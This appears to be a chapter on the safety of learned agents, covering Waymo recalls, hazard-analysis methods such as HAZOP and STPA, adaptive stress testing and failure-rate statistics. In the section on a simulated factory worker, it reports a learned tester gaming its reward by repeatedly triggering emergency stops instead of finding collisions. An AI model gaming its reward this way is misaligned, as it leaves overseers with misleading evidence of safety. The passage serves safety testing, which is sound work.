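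The expected number of failures is the number of times the cars meet a hazard multiplied by the chance that they mishandle it. Suppose the fleet would meet 50 flooded high-speed roads in a year and drive into 20% of them, for 10 failures. Restrictions that prevent 90% of these encounters would leave 5, with 1 failure. To get the same result through training, Waymo would have to cut the chance of mishandling a flood from 20% to 2%. Restrictions can be put in place much faster than retraining, and they work even if nobody knows why the cars fail.

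Weather controls and map changes don't make the car better at handling water, so a car that meets a flood they don't cover is as likely to drive in as before. Weather controls depend on forecasts, so they can miss a road flooded by a burst pipe on a dry day, and map changes protect only the places somebody has marked.

Narrowing a driverless car's operating domain is a practical answer to the demand for full coverage because it reduces the number of hazards that training must include. Expanding the domain adds hazards again. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to a California regulator says that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger domain in November 2025, including San Diego and Sacramento.

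### Closed ramps and cones

On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for the recall that followed, states that the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve the cars' detection of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

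In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise road closures. Closures are a familiar kind of hazard, so these were probably arranged in unfamiliar ways, though the filing doesn't establish that such signs were missing or rare in training. The zones were planned in advance, so Waymo could have kept the cars out by marking the closures on its maps, even if the cars didn't recognise them.

In the Bay Area, according to the filing, the cause was wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This leaves open whether the cars missed the hazard or recognised it and responded wrongly. The remedy doesn't settle the question, because the new software was meant to improve both recognition and priorities. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might already be in a construction zone, which limits the harm after either kind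 of mistake.

#### A stopped school bus

An earlier recall shows more clearly how a car can recognise a hazard and still respond wrongly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on while children might still be crossing. Waymo had designed the cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A waiting car's software could calculate that the car was in the bus's way, and the rule against blocking the bus then overrode the rule to wait.

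The rule about obstruction predated the failures, which began only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new predictions caused the software to classify the car as blocking the bus more often. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault, and recalled 3,067 vehicles.

The cars already had a response to stopped school buses, but a change in another part of the software disrupted it. A list of the hazards in training would therefore not have revealed this fault. Engineers need to recheck how the cars respond to hazards after software changes, even if the roads and the rules stay the same.

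The remedy was a software update that prioritized waiting for the bus, but it may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. They could come from the same conflict between rules or from another fault.

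### The freeway ban

Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a recall notice listing eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

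The public accounts don't give the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so they can't establish whether each remedy covered only the arrangement that had prompted it. The failures changed in form, from ramp signs in April to cones in May, which is consistent with remedies that narrow. But the remedies could also have prevented most failures while a few continued. Eight incidents would be 1% of encounters if the cars had met 800 closures, and 0.01% if they had met 80,000.

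The dates are also uncertain. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the last three entries on 9 November, after the update. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates an incident on US Route 101, also with three cars, to 5 November. If these are the same incident and the earlier date is right, the incident is not evidence that the update failed.

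Counting cars also exaggerates the number of separate gaps in coverage. Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the seven entries may reflect only one or two confusing layouts. Shared software makes a gap more dangerous in a fleet than in a single car because many cars can repeat the mistake, whereas a human driver who misreads cones does not cause other drivers to misread them.

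The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, citing repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Its cars had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company also filed a recall related to closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. As in the flood case, the interim remedy was to narrow the operating domain, this time by excluding all freeways.

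#### Police who direct traffic

Another freeway incident happened during a traffic break, when police slow all traffic so that crews can work on the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to stop drivers from passing. A Waymo car tried to pass anyway and, Rivers reports, drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

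Of the hazards in the 2026 incidents, the traffic break is the most likely to have been left out of training. But patrol cars, flashing lights and slow traffic are all familiar, and only their combination is unusual. A policy that had learned to overtake slow vehicles might treat the patrol car as another slow vehicle. Hogan blames the difficulty of interpreting new situations, but also says that anyone who drives on California's freeways for long enough will meet a traffic break. Waymo's engineers could well have known about traffic breaks and included them in training, but the published accounts don't settle whether they did.

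The second November recall concerned people who direct traffic by hand at intersections. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. This suggests that the software did not keep the last instruction in force. The car had already recognised the officer and responded correctly, so the failure apparently came from the brief interruption rather than from an unfamiliar hazard. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

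### A better average with known gaps

Despite these problems, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. *Fortune* reported the finding in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. It comes from the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, an earlier company study:

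1. They count the crashes that Waymo has reported to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, and divide by the miles driven.
2. They estimate a human crash rate from police records and traffic volumes in the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.
3. They raise the human rate to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA puts at about 32% of the total.

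The third step favours Waymo but can't explain most of the difference. If the newer analysis used the same correction, removing it would lower the human rate to 68% of the corrected figure. Waymo's injury crash rate would then be 0.18/0.68 ≈ 26% of the human rate, still about 74% lower. The earlier study covered only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways. Waymo produced both analyses, and deaths are too rare for 270 million miles to settle how its cars compare with human drivers on fatal crashes.

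Driverless cars can have a good average safety record even if their training didn't cover every hazard. Suppose that human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 18. If the cars then have 5 more crashes because they meet a hazard they can't handle, their total is still 77% lower than the human drivers'. Most injuries come from common situations, and a car that never gets drunk or tired can avoid enough crashes in those to outweigh many failures in rare ones. Human drivers' training has gaps too, since few of them practise driving in floods.

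The failures described in the recalls would also barely affect the injury-crash rate, which can stay low while the cars repeatedly make a dangerous mistake. The car that entered the flood was empty, and Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault and no injuries from the autumn freeway entries. Other safeguards, such as the cars' ability to detect and avoid people, may have prevented the mistakes from causing harm.

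The safety record of deployed driverless cars suggests that a car can be safer than a human driver, on average, without complete hazard coverage. But the record is a poor guide to the risk of severe accidents that affect many cars at once, such as those caused by a sudden flood across a city, because the fleet may never have met such a hazard in the miles it has driven.

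## Checking a training environment by structured hazard analysis

Waymo found several faults in its cars only after incidents on public roads. Structured hazard analysis is meant to find such faults earlier. A team that knows the system works through a description of it in a fixed order, asking at each point what could go wrong. The team can do this before training, to decide what the simulator and reward must contain, and again afterwards, to decide what to test.

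The analysis starts from the operating domain. For the delivery robot, this might be one office floor on weekdays, with the lights on, people in the corridors, and floors that are either dry or freshly mopped. This limits the search for hazards, since snow, for example, can be left out. But a burst pipe could still leave the robot in standing water, which is outside the domain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a vehicle also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces it out of its operating domain at short notice.

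### Four areas of scenarios

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, deals with vehicles that cause harm although nothing in them has broken. The cause may be a gap in the specification or a limit in performance, such as software that misreads a scene. The standard divides scenarios into four areas, which for the robot might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
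|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: grey tiles | Area 2: stairs beside an office door |
| Unknown | Area 4: red linoleum | Area 3: red resin |

A scenario counts as hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour, so the area it falls in depends on the agent as well as the world. Retraining can make a harmless scenario hazardous, much as Waymo's August 2025 software release did with stopped school buses.

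*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that identifying a hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it moves it from area 2 to area 1. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that engineers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, but for unknown ones they need statistical tests showing that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Before release, they must also plan how to monitor the vehicles in use. The standard therefore doesn't require training to include every hazard. It allows for some hazards to remain unknown, and its remedies include restricting what the vehicle does.

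Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A hundred known scenarios that each cause harm once in 10 million deliveries together cause harm once in 100,000 deliveries. A single unknown scenario that causes harm once in 1,000 deliveries is a hundred times as dangerous as all of them combined.

Engineers must also allow for conditions that tend to occur together. If floors are wet 2% of the time and corridors are crowded 5% of the time, and the two are independent, they will coincide 0.1% of the time. But if cleaners mop as people leave work, half of the wet floors might be in crowded corridors, which would raise the figure to 1%. A simulator that samples the two conditions independently would then produce the combination a tenth as often as it occurs in use.

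### HAZOP and its guide words

Engineers at the chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for chemical plants. A HAZOP team combines a part of the system and one of its parameters with a guide word. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve (the part), flow (the parameter) and "too much" (the guide word). The team then looks for causes and consequences of too much flow. The paper adds that the standard guide words need adapting for automated vehicles.

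For the delivery robot, the intended behaviour might be to wait until an automatic door is fully open and then go through. Some of the usual guide words suggest these deviations:

- **No:** the robot does not wait, and hits the door.
- **Late:** it enters as the door starts to close.
- **As well as:** it goes through correctly, but somebody's hand is in the gap.
- **Other than:** the door leads to a stairwell instead of a corridor.

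The simulator's builders can then check whether the training levels include each deviation. If no level has a door that opens onto a stairwell, the team has found a gap without needing a record of such an accident.

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applied guide words to diagrams of three robots and their users. One robot helps patients in elderly care stand up and walk. A precondition for standing is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this precondition describes a case where the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, and may fall. With nine conditions and six guide words, this task alone had 54 possible deviations.

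An analyst considered 993 deviations in the tasks and messages of the whole walking robot and identified 16 hazards in less than half a month. An earlier workshop between a safety analyst and robotics experts had listed only six of the 16. It missed hazards such as the robot disturbing medical staff during an intervention, which matters in an emergency.

### STPA and unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the harm and works back to its causes. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps:

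1. The team lists losses, such as an injured visitor or a destroyed robot. It then lists hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst environment.
2. It draws the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, what those commands act on and what feedback comes back.
3. It looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
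4. It works out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen or why a safe command might have no effect.

"Hazard" has a narrower meaning in STPA than in most discussions of reinforcement learning. A robot too close to an open drop would count as a hazard, but a staircase would not, because it is part of the environment. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the robot must keep a minimum distance from open drops".

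They divide unsafe control actions into four types, shown here for the robot's command to stop:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The robot rolls towards the stairs without stopping |
| Given when harmful | It stops in a fire exit during an evacuation |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It stops after its front wheels have passed the top step |
| Ended too soon or applied too long | It moves off while a visitor is still stepping over it |

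Waymo's cars made the last kind of mistake at stopped school buses.

STPA is particularly useful for anticipating accidents in which every part works as designed. One of Leveson and Thomas's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded. The software treated these as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The designers expected the signals, but the software requirements didn't cover them. Reinforcement learning could produce the same fault if the simulated leg sensors never gave a false signal, because the agent would learn to rely on them completely.

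### A wheeled vehicle, stage by stage

Hazard analysis affects an agent only if someone turns its results into training requirements. Imrie and colleagues propose a method for this called AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS, a framework for building a documented argument that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its intended use. They illustrate the six stages of AMLAS-RL with a simulated goods vehicle that must reach a destination while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones.

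In **stage 1 (scoping)**, the team describes the operating domain and sets safety requirements. A HAZOP study found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could put the goods at serious risk. The team also considered the danger to operators who must retrieve a damaged vehicle. The simulator contains no operators, so the team could not have found this danger in training data. The danger affects the agent only through a limit on collisions.

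**Stage 2, requirements for the agent.** The team translates the system's requirements into requirements for the learned component. They change little because the agent controls the whole vehicle. The team notes that the limits on collisions and unsafe zones may conflict with reaching the goal, so the engineers know the reward may need penalties for breaking those limits.

**Stage 3, data.** AMLAS asks for four properties in training data, and Imrie and colleagues apply them to a simulator:

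- **Relevance:** simulated inputs must match those of the deployed vehicle, which here has three sets of 16 range sensors.
- **Accuracy:** the simulated vehicle must move and respond as the real one does.
- **Balance:** training must encourage exploration and return to situations often enough where appropriate.
- **Completeness:** the simulator must cover the operating domain adequately, including the possible positions of the goal, obstacle and zones.

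The example assumes that the simulator models the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so it doesn't test accuracy. Balance is the weakest point, because random placement makes some layouts very rare. If the arena were 4 metres square, only about 1% of runs would start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, or about five of the 500 training runs initially planned.

This stage also produces separate plans for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they build the agent, so they can't train the agent on the verification tests.

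**Stage 4, learning.** The developers write the reward and train the agent. In the example, the vehicle earns points for each reduction in its distance to the goal, multiplied by a factor β. It loses 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The progress points add up to

β × (starting distance − final distance),

so, apart from discounting, all routes that reach the goal earn the same amount of progress reward. Comparing the reward with the requirements reveals two gaps. The vehicle has enough energy for 250 steps, but the reward doesn't charge for energy, and training runs could last 500 steps. The team allowed this to encourage exploration. The reward also treats the 21st step in an unsafe zone just like the first, although the requirement sets a limit of 20.

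Such a comparison should include a few values calculated by hand. The penalties in the published formula have the wrong sign, so a collision would add 10 points. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but the same mistake in working code would train the vehicle to crash.

**Stage 5, verification.** The verifiers ran their own random tests and the 250 trials near the obstacle that the vehicle failed. They also used model checking, in which they built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 trials and calculated its results with a program.

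| Requirement | Developers, 1,000 random runs | Verifiers, 500 random runs | Verifiers, 250 starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of runs | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collide in at most 10% of runs | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The passes are less convincing than they look. With 1,000 runs, chance can move the measured success rate by 3 percentage points, so a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of 57%. The model check also used trials of the same agent, so it could repeat an error in the simulator.

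The figures for unsafe zones are averages, but the requirement limits how long the vehicle stays there on each mission. If the vehicle spent 50 steps in unsafe zones on a quarter of its missions and 4 on the rest, it would average 15.5 steps and pass this check, despite breaking the limit on one mission in four.

Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to stage 3 to reconsider the training and test plans. Adding more starts near the obstacle would be an obvious change, but the verifiers would then need a new test of something else.

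**Stage 6, deployment.** The team tests the agent inside the complete system and logs its errors. The log must record sequences of actions, because a dangerous action may follow from several earlier ones. A vehicle might also learn to drive in reverse all the time, which could satisfy the reward but endanger the goods, depending on how the vehicle carries them. The example vehicle did not reach this stage because it had failed verification.

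### A drone in the wind

*RL-STPA* adapts STPA to agents whose decisions come from a single neural network. Analysts can't divide such a network into separate controllers, so they divide the task instead. The researchers trained a simulated delivery drone on the whole task for 20 million steps, then split the task into three subtasks: flying to a point, avoiding obstacles, and descending to land.

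The analysis listed four losses, including injury and damage to the drone. It also listed three hazards, one of which was coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. For obstacle avoidance, the unsafe actions were failing to avoid an obstacle, swerving when there was none, reacting too late and reacting too weakly.

The next step is a perturbation grid, a set of tests that vary conditions systematically. The method includes proposed ranges for noisy or blocked sensors, delayed signals, slow motors, wind, fog and moving obstacles. Five settings for each of eight quantities would make 390,625 combinations. The published tests vary only the wind and the number of trees.

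The drone had to get past a tree to reach a point on the other side. It succeeded in all 20 runs without wind and all 20 in a light breeze (2.25 metres per second). Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% in medium wind (9 metres per second) and 40% in heavy wind (18 metres per second). With three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90% of runs.

Each figure rests on only 20 runs. Even with 20 successes in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, since 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. The drop from 100% to 55% is too large to attribute to chance, but chance could easily explain both the difference between medium and heavy wind (11 successes against 8) and the two failures with three trees.

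The success rate also overstated the drone's safety. Even without wind, when its success rate was 100%, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum, which is a listed hazard. This makes it hard to accept the researchers' judgement that the drone is safe in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. At that wind speed it also failed once in 20 runs, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%.

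The researchers blamed a lack of exposure to wind and other disturbances in training. They added wind stages of 3 million steps each and a new penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but the paper reports no results for either change. It therefore shows how hazard analysis can suggest changes to training, but not that those changes work.

More training may not help in the heaviest wind, because the mission limits the drone to 15 metres per second. If that limit applies to its speed through the air, no policy could make progress against a headwind of 18 metres per second. The practical solution would then be to exclude such winds from the operating domain.

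### A coverage table for the delivery robot

A team can combine these checks in a table with one row per hazard. The figures below are invented. Penalties are in reward points, and each held-out test uses levels the robot did not train on.

| Hazard | Present in training? | Frequency in training | Frequency in use | Penalty | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs at the end of a corridor | Yes | 5% | 5% | 500 | 0 falls in 300 runs |
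| Stairs beside an office door | No | 0% | 2% | 500 | 31 falls in 100 runs |
| Mopped floor | Yes, but with too much grip | 2% | 2% | 500 | None |
| Mopped floor in a crowded corridor | Yes, but with too much grip | 0.1% | 1% | 5,000 | 0 collisions in 20 runs |
| Hand in a closing door | Yes | 3% | 0.1% | None | 12 injuries in 100 runs |
| Red resin | No | 0% | Unknown | None | None |

The closing door needs attention first, because the reward has no penalty for this hazard. The hazard is already 30 times as common in training as in use. Adding more levels with closing doors, without adding a penalty, could make the robot worse, as happened with Shen's rule-breaking agents.

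The reward includes a penalty for stairs beside office doors, but the robot never incurs it, so the team should add training levels that contain such stairs. The old test would then mostly measure practice on a familiar arrangement, so a new test might put stairs behind a glass door or halfway along a corridor.

The team has to measure real floors and adjust the simulator, because adding more levels with mopped floors would not correct the simulated grip. Until then, the 20 clean runs in crowded corridors are weak evidence, because they used the same incorrect grip. Even with accurate grip, 20 clean runs would be consistent with a collision rate of 14%. If the robot makes 100 deliveries a day, it meets this hazard about once a day, so at that rate it could hit somebody about once every seven working days.

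The row for corridor stairs looks complete, but 300 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. With five such encounters a day, that could mean a fall every 20 working days. The team should set the highest acceptable failure rate before it sees the results.

Nobody can properly fill in the row for red resin. The team could keep the robot off unfamiliar floors, or give it an alarm and a person to call. The empty cells make the gap visible, but only because somebody thought of resin.

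The team needs to recheck the table after every software change, as with Waymo's school bus rule. The table could also record who is at risk and how severe the harm could be. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found 178 risk factors in the 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning they examined, of which 148 mainly threatened the agent itself and only 10 threatened people or other agents. A team that copied its rows from published experiments would therefore list many more ways to damage a robot than ways for the robot to hurt a visitor.

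### How complete the list is

Expert analysis can find hazards that appear in no data, such as those involving the operators who retrieve damaged vehicles. If the simulator can't produce a hazard, neither more training nor a larger random test will reveal it. But the experts have to think of each hazard. In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks "Have you thought of everything?" and, if so, "how do you know?" He argues that analysts cannot answer these questions with common methods such as HAZOP.

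Leveson and Thomas describe their four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe command fits one of them. A team can still miss contexts in which a command is unsafe. For example, the table for the robot's stop command has a place for stopping in a fire exit, but an analyst has to think of an evacuation to list it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to build loss scenarios, partly to help reviewers find gaps.

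Neither AMLAS-RL nor RL-STPA proves that its list is complete. AMLAS-RL assumes the system's safety requirements are correct and relies on other parts of the safety case for evidence of this. *RL-STPA* states that it cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario and that perturbation tests may miss rare cases. Guiochet writes that no single technique finds all hazards and that his own method leaves out conditions such as lighting. That omission would be serious for a robot that relies on cameras. Adding conditions quickly increases the work, since six hazards in four kinds of light and three levels of crowding need 72 rows.

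Comparing methods helps only a little in judging how many hazards an analysis has missed. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and many more scenarios. They have an interest in the result, since Leveson developed STPA. Even if the result is right, such a comparison can't reveal a hazard that all the methods missed. Similarly, Guiochet's 16 hazards show that the workshop missed at least ten, but not how many the longer analysis missed.

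A better test compares the list with accidents that the analysts didn't know about. Leveson and Thomas mention some cases in which only STPA found the cause of such an accident. Suokas and Pyy made this comparison systematically in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants, and 18 more from a data bank, to evaluate HAZOP and three other methods. The delivery robot's team could similarly log every near miss in a supervised trial and check whether the table already had a row for it.

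## Searching for missed hazards and estimating how many remain

Engineers use programs that try thousands of situations in a simulator to look for ones in which an agent fails. This search may reveal hazards that nobody had thought of. Engineers can then use statistics to estimate how much the search, or a period of real use, has missed.

### A tester that learns to cause failures

In adaptive stress testing, the search program is itself a reinforcement learning agent. It controls the robot's surroundings, and its reward depends on making the robot fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop that would work like this for the delivery robot:

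1. The tester chooses what the surroundings do next. A visitor might step backwards, or the camera might lose an image.
2. The simulator carries out this choice and then lets the robot act.
3. The simulator returns the probability of the tester's choice and a signal that shows whether a failure has occurred.
4. The tester receives a reward based on both, and learns to choose better in later runs.

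The tester searches for the most probable failure. It needs access to the simulator's controls but not to the robot's software. In a simple version, the reward for each choice is the logarithm of that choice's probability, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable path to a failure earns the highest total reward.

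Suppose the robot hits a visitor who steps backwards (a 1 in 100 chance) just as the camera loses an image (1 in 50). If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 5,000, which gives a score of about −8.5. A collision that needs three visitors to step backwards at once has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance and scores about −13.8. The tester therefore learns to produce the first collision.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) tried the method on a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft, looking for the most likely ways two planes could nearly collide. Lee also describes a differential version that finds failures that occur in one system but not in another. Engineers could use it on software updates like Waymo's August 2025 release to search for situations that only the new version mishandles. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method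 to cars. In that study, deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than Monte Carlo tree search, an older method that explores branching sequences of choices, and found them more efficiently.

The results depend on the simulator's probabilities and on the choices it gives the tester. If the simulator's builders wrongly set the chance of a lost image at 1 in 50,000, the tester will rank that collision as less likely than the one with three visitors. If none of the choices puts resin on the floor, the tester will never find how the robot responds to resin.

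*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports two further problems. The tester tends to find failures that no driver could have avoided, such as a pedestrian stepping out a metre in front of a fast car, and to find the same types of failure repeatedly. Regret-seeking adversaries used in training largely avoid the first problem, because regret is zero where even the best policy fails. The second is harder to avoid, because small variations on the most likely failure get almost as high a score.

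### A simulated worker that gamed its reward

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tested the control software of a mobile robot that carries parts around a car factory. Ceiling cameras track the robot and nearby workers, and the software predicts where people will walk. As a backup, laser scanners stop the robot if something comes too close. The tester tried to cause collisions by controlling a simulated worker's walking speed and direction. Huck and colleagues did not count collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

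The experiments used three starting positions and three scanner settings, one with no scanner. The best learned tester caused more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 configurations. There were only nine combinations of position and scanner setting, each run three times, so the 27 configurations are probably these repeated runs, but the advantage is still too consistent to be luck.

A first version of the tester did worse, finding more collisions than random sampling in only 19 of the 27. It earned up to 1 point per time step for being close to the moving robot and between 100 and 200 points for a collision. The simulated worker often learned to earn points steadily without a collision by walking in front of the robot, triggering an emergency stop, stepping away so that the robot restarted, and repeating this until time ran out. Ending such runs early reduced the problem but didn't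 remove it.

Huck and colleagues then changed the reward so that the tester received only the highest risk score of the run. Repeated near misses no longer added up, and they found no more gaming. Computing time also fell by 19% to 61%, depending on the configuration. A tester with a faulty reward may find few collisions because it has found an easier way to score, and a team could mistake this for evidence that the robot is safe.

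### Many failures of a few kinds

Many collisions may have the same cause, so Huck and colleagues sorted them by direction, speed and whether the scanner had already reacted. This gave nine possible types, or eight without a scanner. Across the nine combinations of position and scanner, the possible types totalled 78. The improved tester found 62 of these, the first version 61 and random sampling 59.

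The learned testers were much better at producing collisions than at finding new types of collision. In one combination, random sampling found seven types and the improved tester found only five. Random sampling therefore found at least two types that the improved tester missed, so it makes sense to use both.

One response is to reward the tester for variety. Corso and colleagues added information about driving to the search and found a larger and more varied set of failures. *Dynasto* (2026) combines a learned adversary, which controls how other traffic behaves, with an evolutionary search over starting conditions. In a highway simulator, it revealed over 22% more failure patterns in two driving systems than the methods it was compared with. *DiCriTest* (2025) also aims to generate tests that are both varied and dangerous.

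A diversity score depends on the features its designers choose. If those features are direction and speed, one software fault can produce nine types of collision, and two unrelated faults can produce the same type. A high score is therefore better evidence that the search was broad than that it was complete.

### Combinations of ordinary conditions

Engineers can also work through combinations of conditions systematically. Suppose the delivery robot's team lists ten conditions, such as lighting, floor surface and crowding, with five settings for each. That makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per simulated run, trying each once would take more than 18 years on one computer. RL-STPA's perturbation grid grows the same way.

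Pairwise testing covers every pair of settings instead, such as dim light with a wet floor. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of settings, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. One run covers 45 of them, which means that the team needs at least 1,125/45 = 25 runs. (The true minimum is somewhat higher, since 25 runs can cover every pair for at most six conditions with five settings.)

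Pairwise testing greatly reduces the number of runs, but it leaves out most combinations of three settings. There are 15,000 such combinations, and one run covers 120, so 25 runs cover at most a fifth. If the robot fails only when the floor is wet, the light is dim and the corridor is crowded, pairwise testing will probably miss the failure. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, give an example with four conditions: an icy road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the road. To cover every combination of four settings, the robot's team would need at least 625 runs.

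One run per pair can also miss failures that happen only some of the time. If the robot fails in 10% of runs on wet floors in dim light, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault. The team would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Finally, these tests vary only the conditions on the list. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes two scenes that both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed pole, and a car should stop and then go once it is safe. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Tests that vary people, poles and signs will distinguish the two scenes only if someone has also listed whether the pole is fixed to the ground.

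### What a clean record shows

If a search or trial finds no failures, a short calculation shows how high the failure rate could still be. Suppose the robot completes n runs without a failure, and each run has the same independent chance p of failing. The probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

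n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line is the rule of three, which relies on ln(1 − p) being close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 deliveries without a failure, the robot could still fail once in every 1,000 deliveries on average.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years.

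That is the minimum, because some cars will be involved in fatal crashes. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If its cars had a death rate 20% below the human one, the company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the same test for injuries would take 161 million miles.

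Larger differences in crash rates can be detected in fewer miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used about 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. This was 68% below the human rate. Chance could change a count of 64 by about a quarter in either direction, far too little to explain the difference.

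The evidence on deaths is still thin. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum. But that minimum assumes no deaths, and Waymo's published comparison doesn't separate fatal crashes from those that cause serious injuries. Its figures imply about three crashes of either kind, against about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The human benchmark also changes over time; it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, 1.09 in 2013 and about 1.20 in 2024.

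#### Whether the mileage argument is fair

In a mailing-list exchange quoted in Chambers's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Derek Jones objects that 100 cars is an absurdly small fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, of City St George's, University of London, replies that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify putting a car into mass use, which a company can't do by first putting 100,000 of them on the road.

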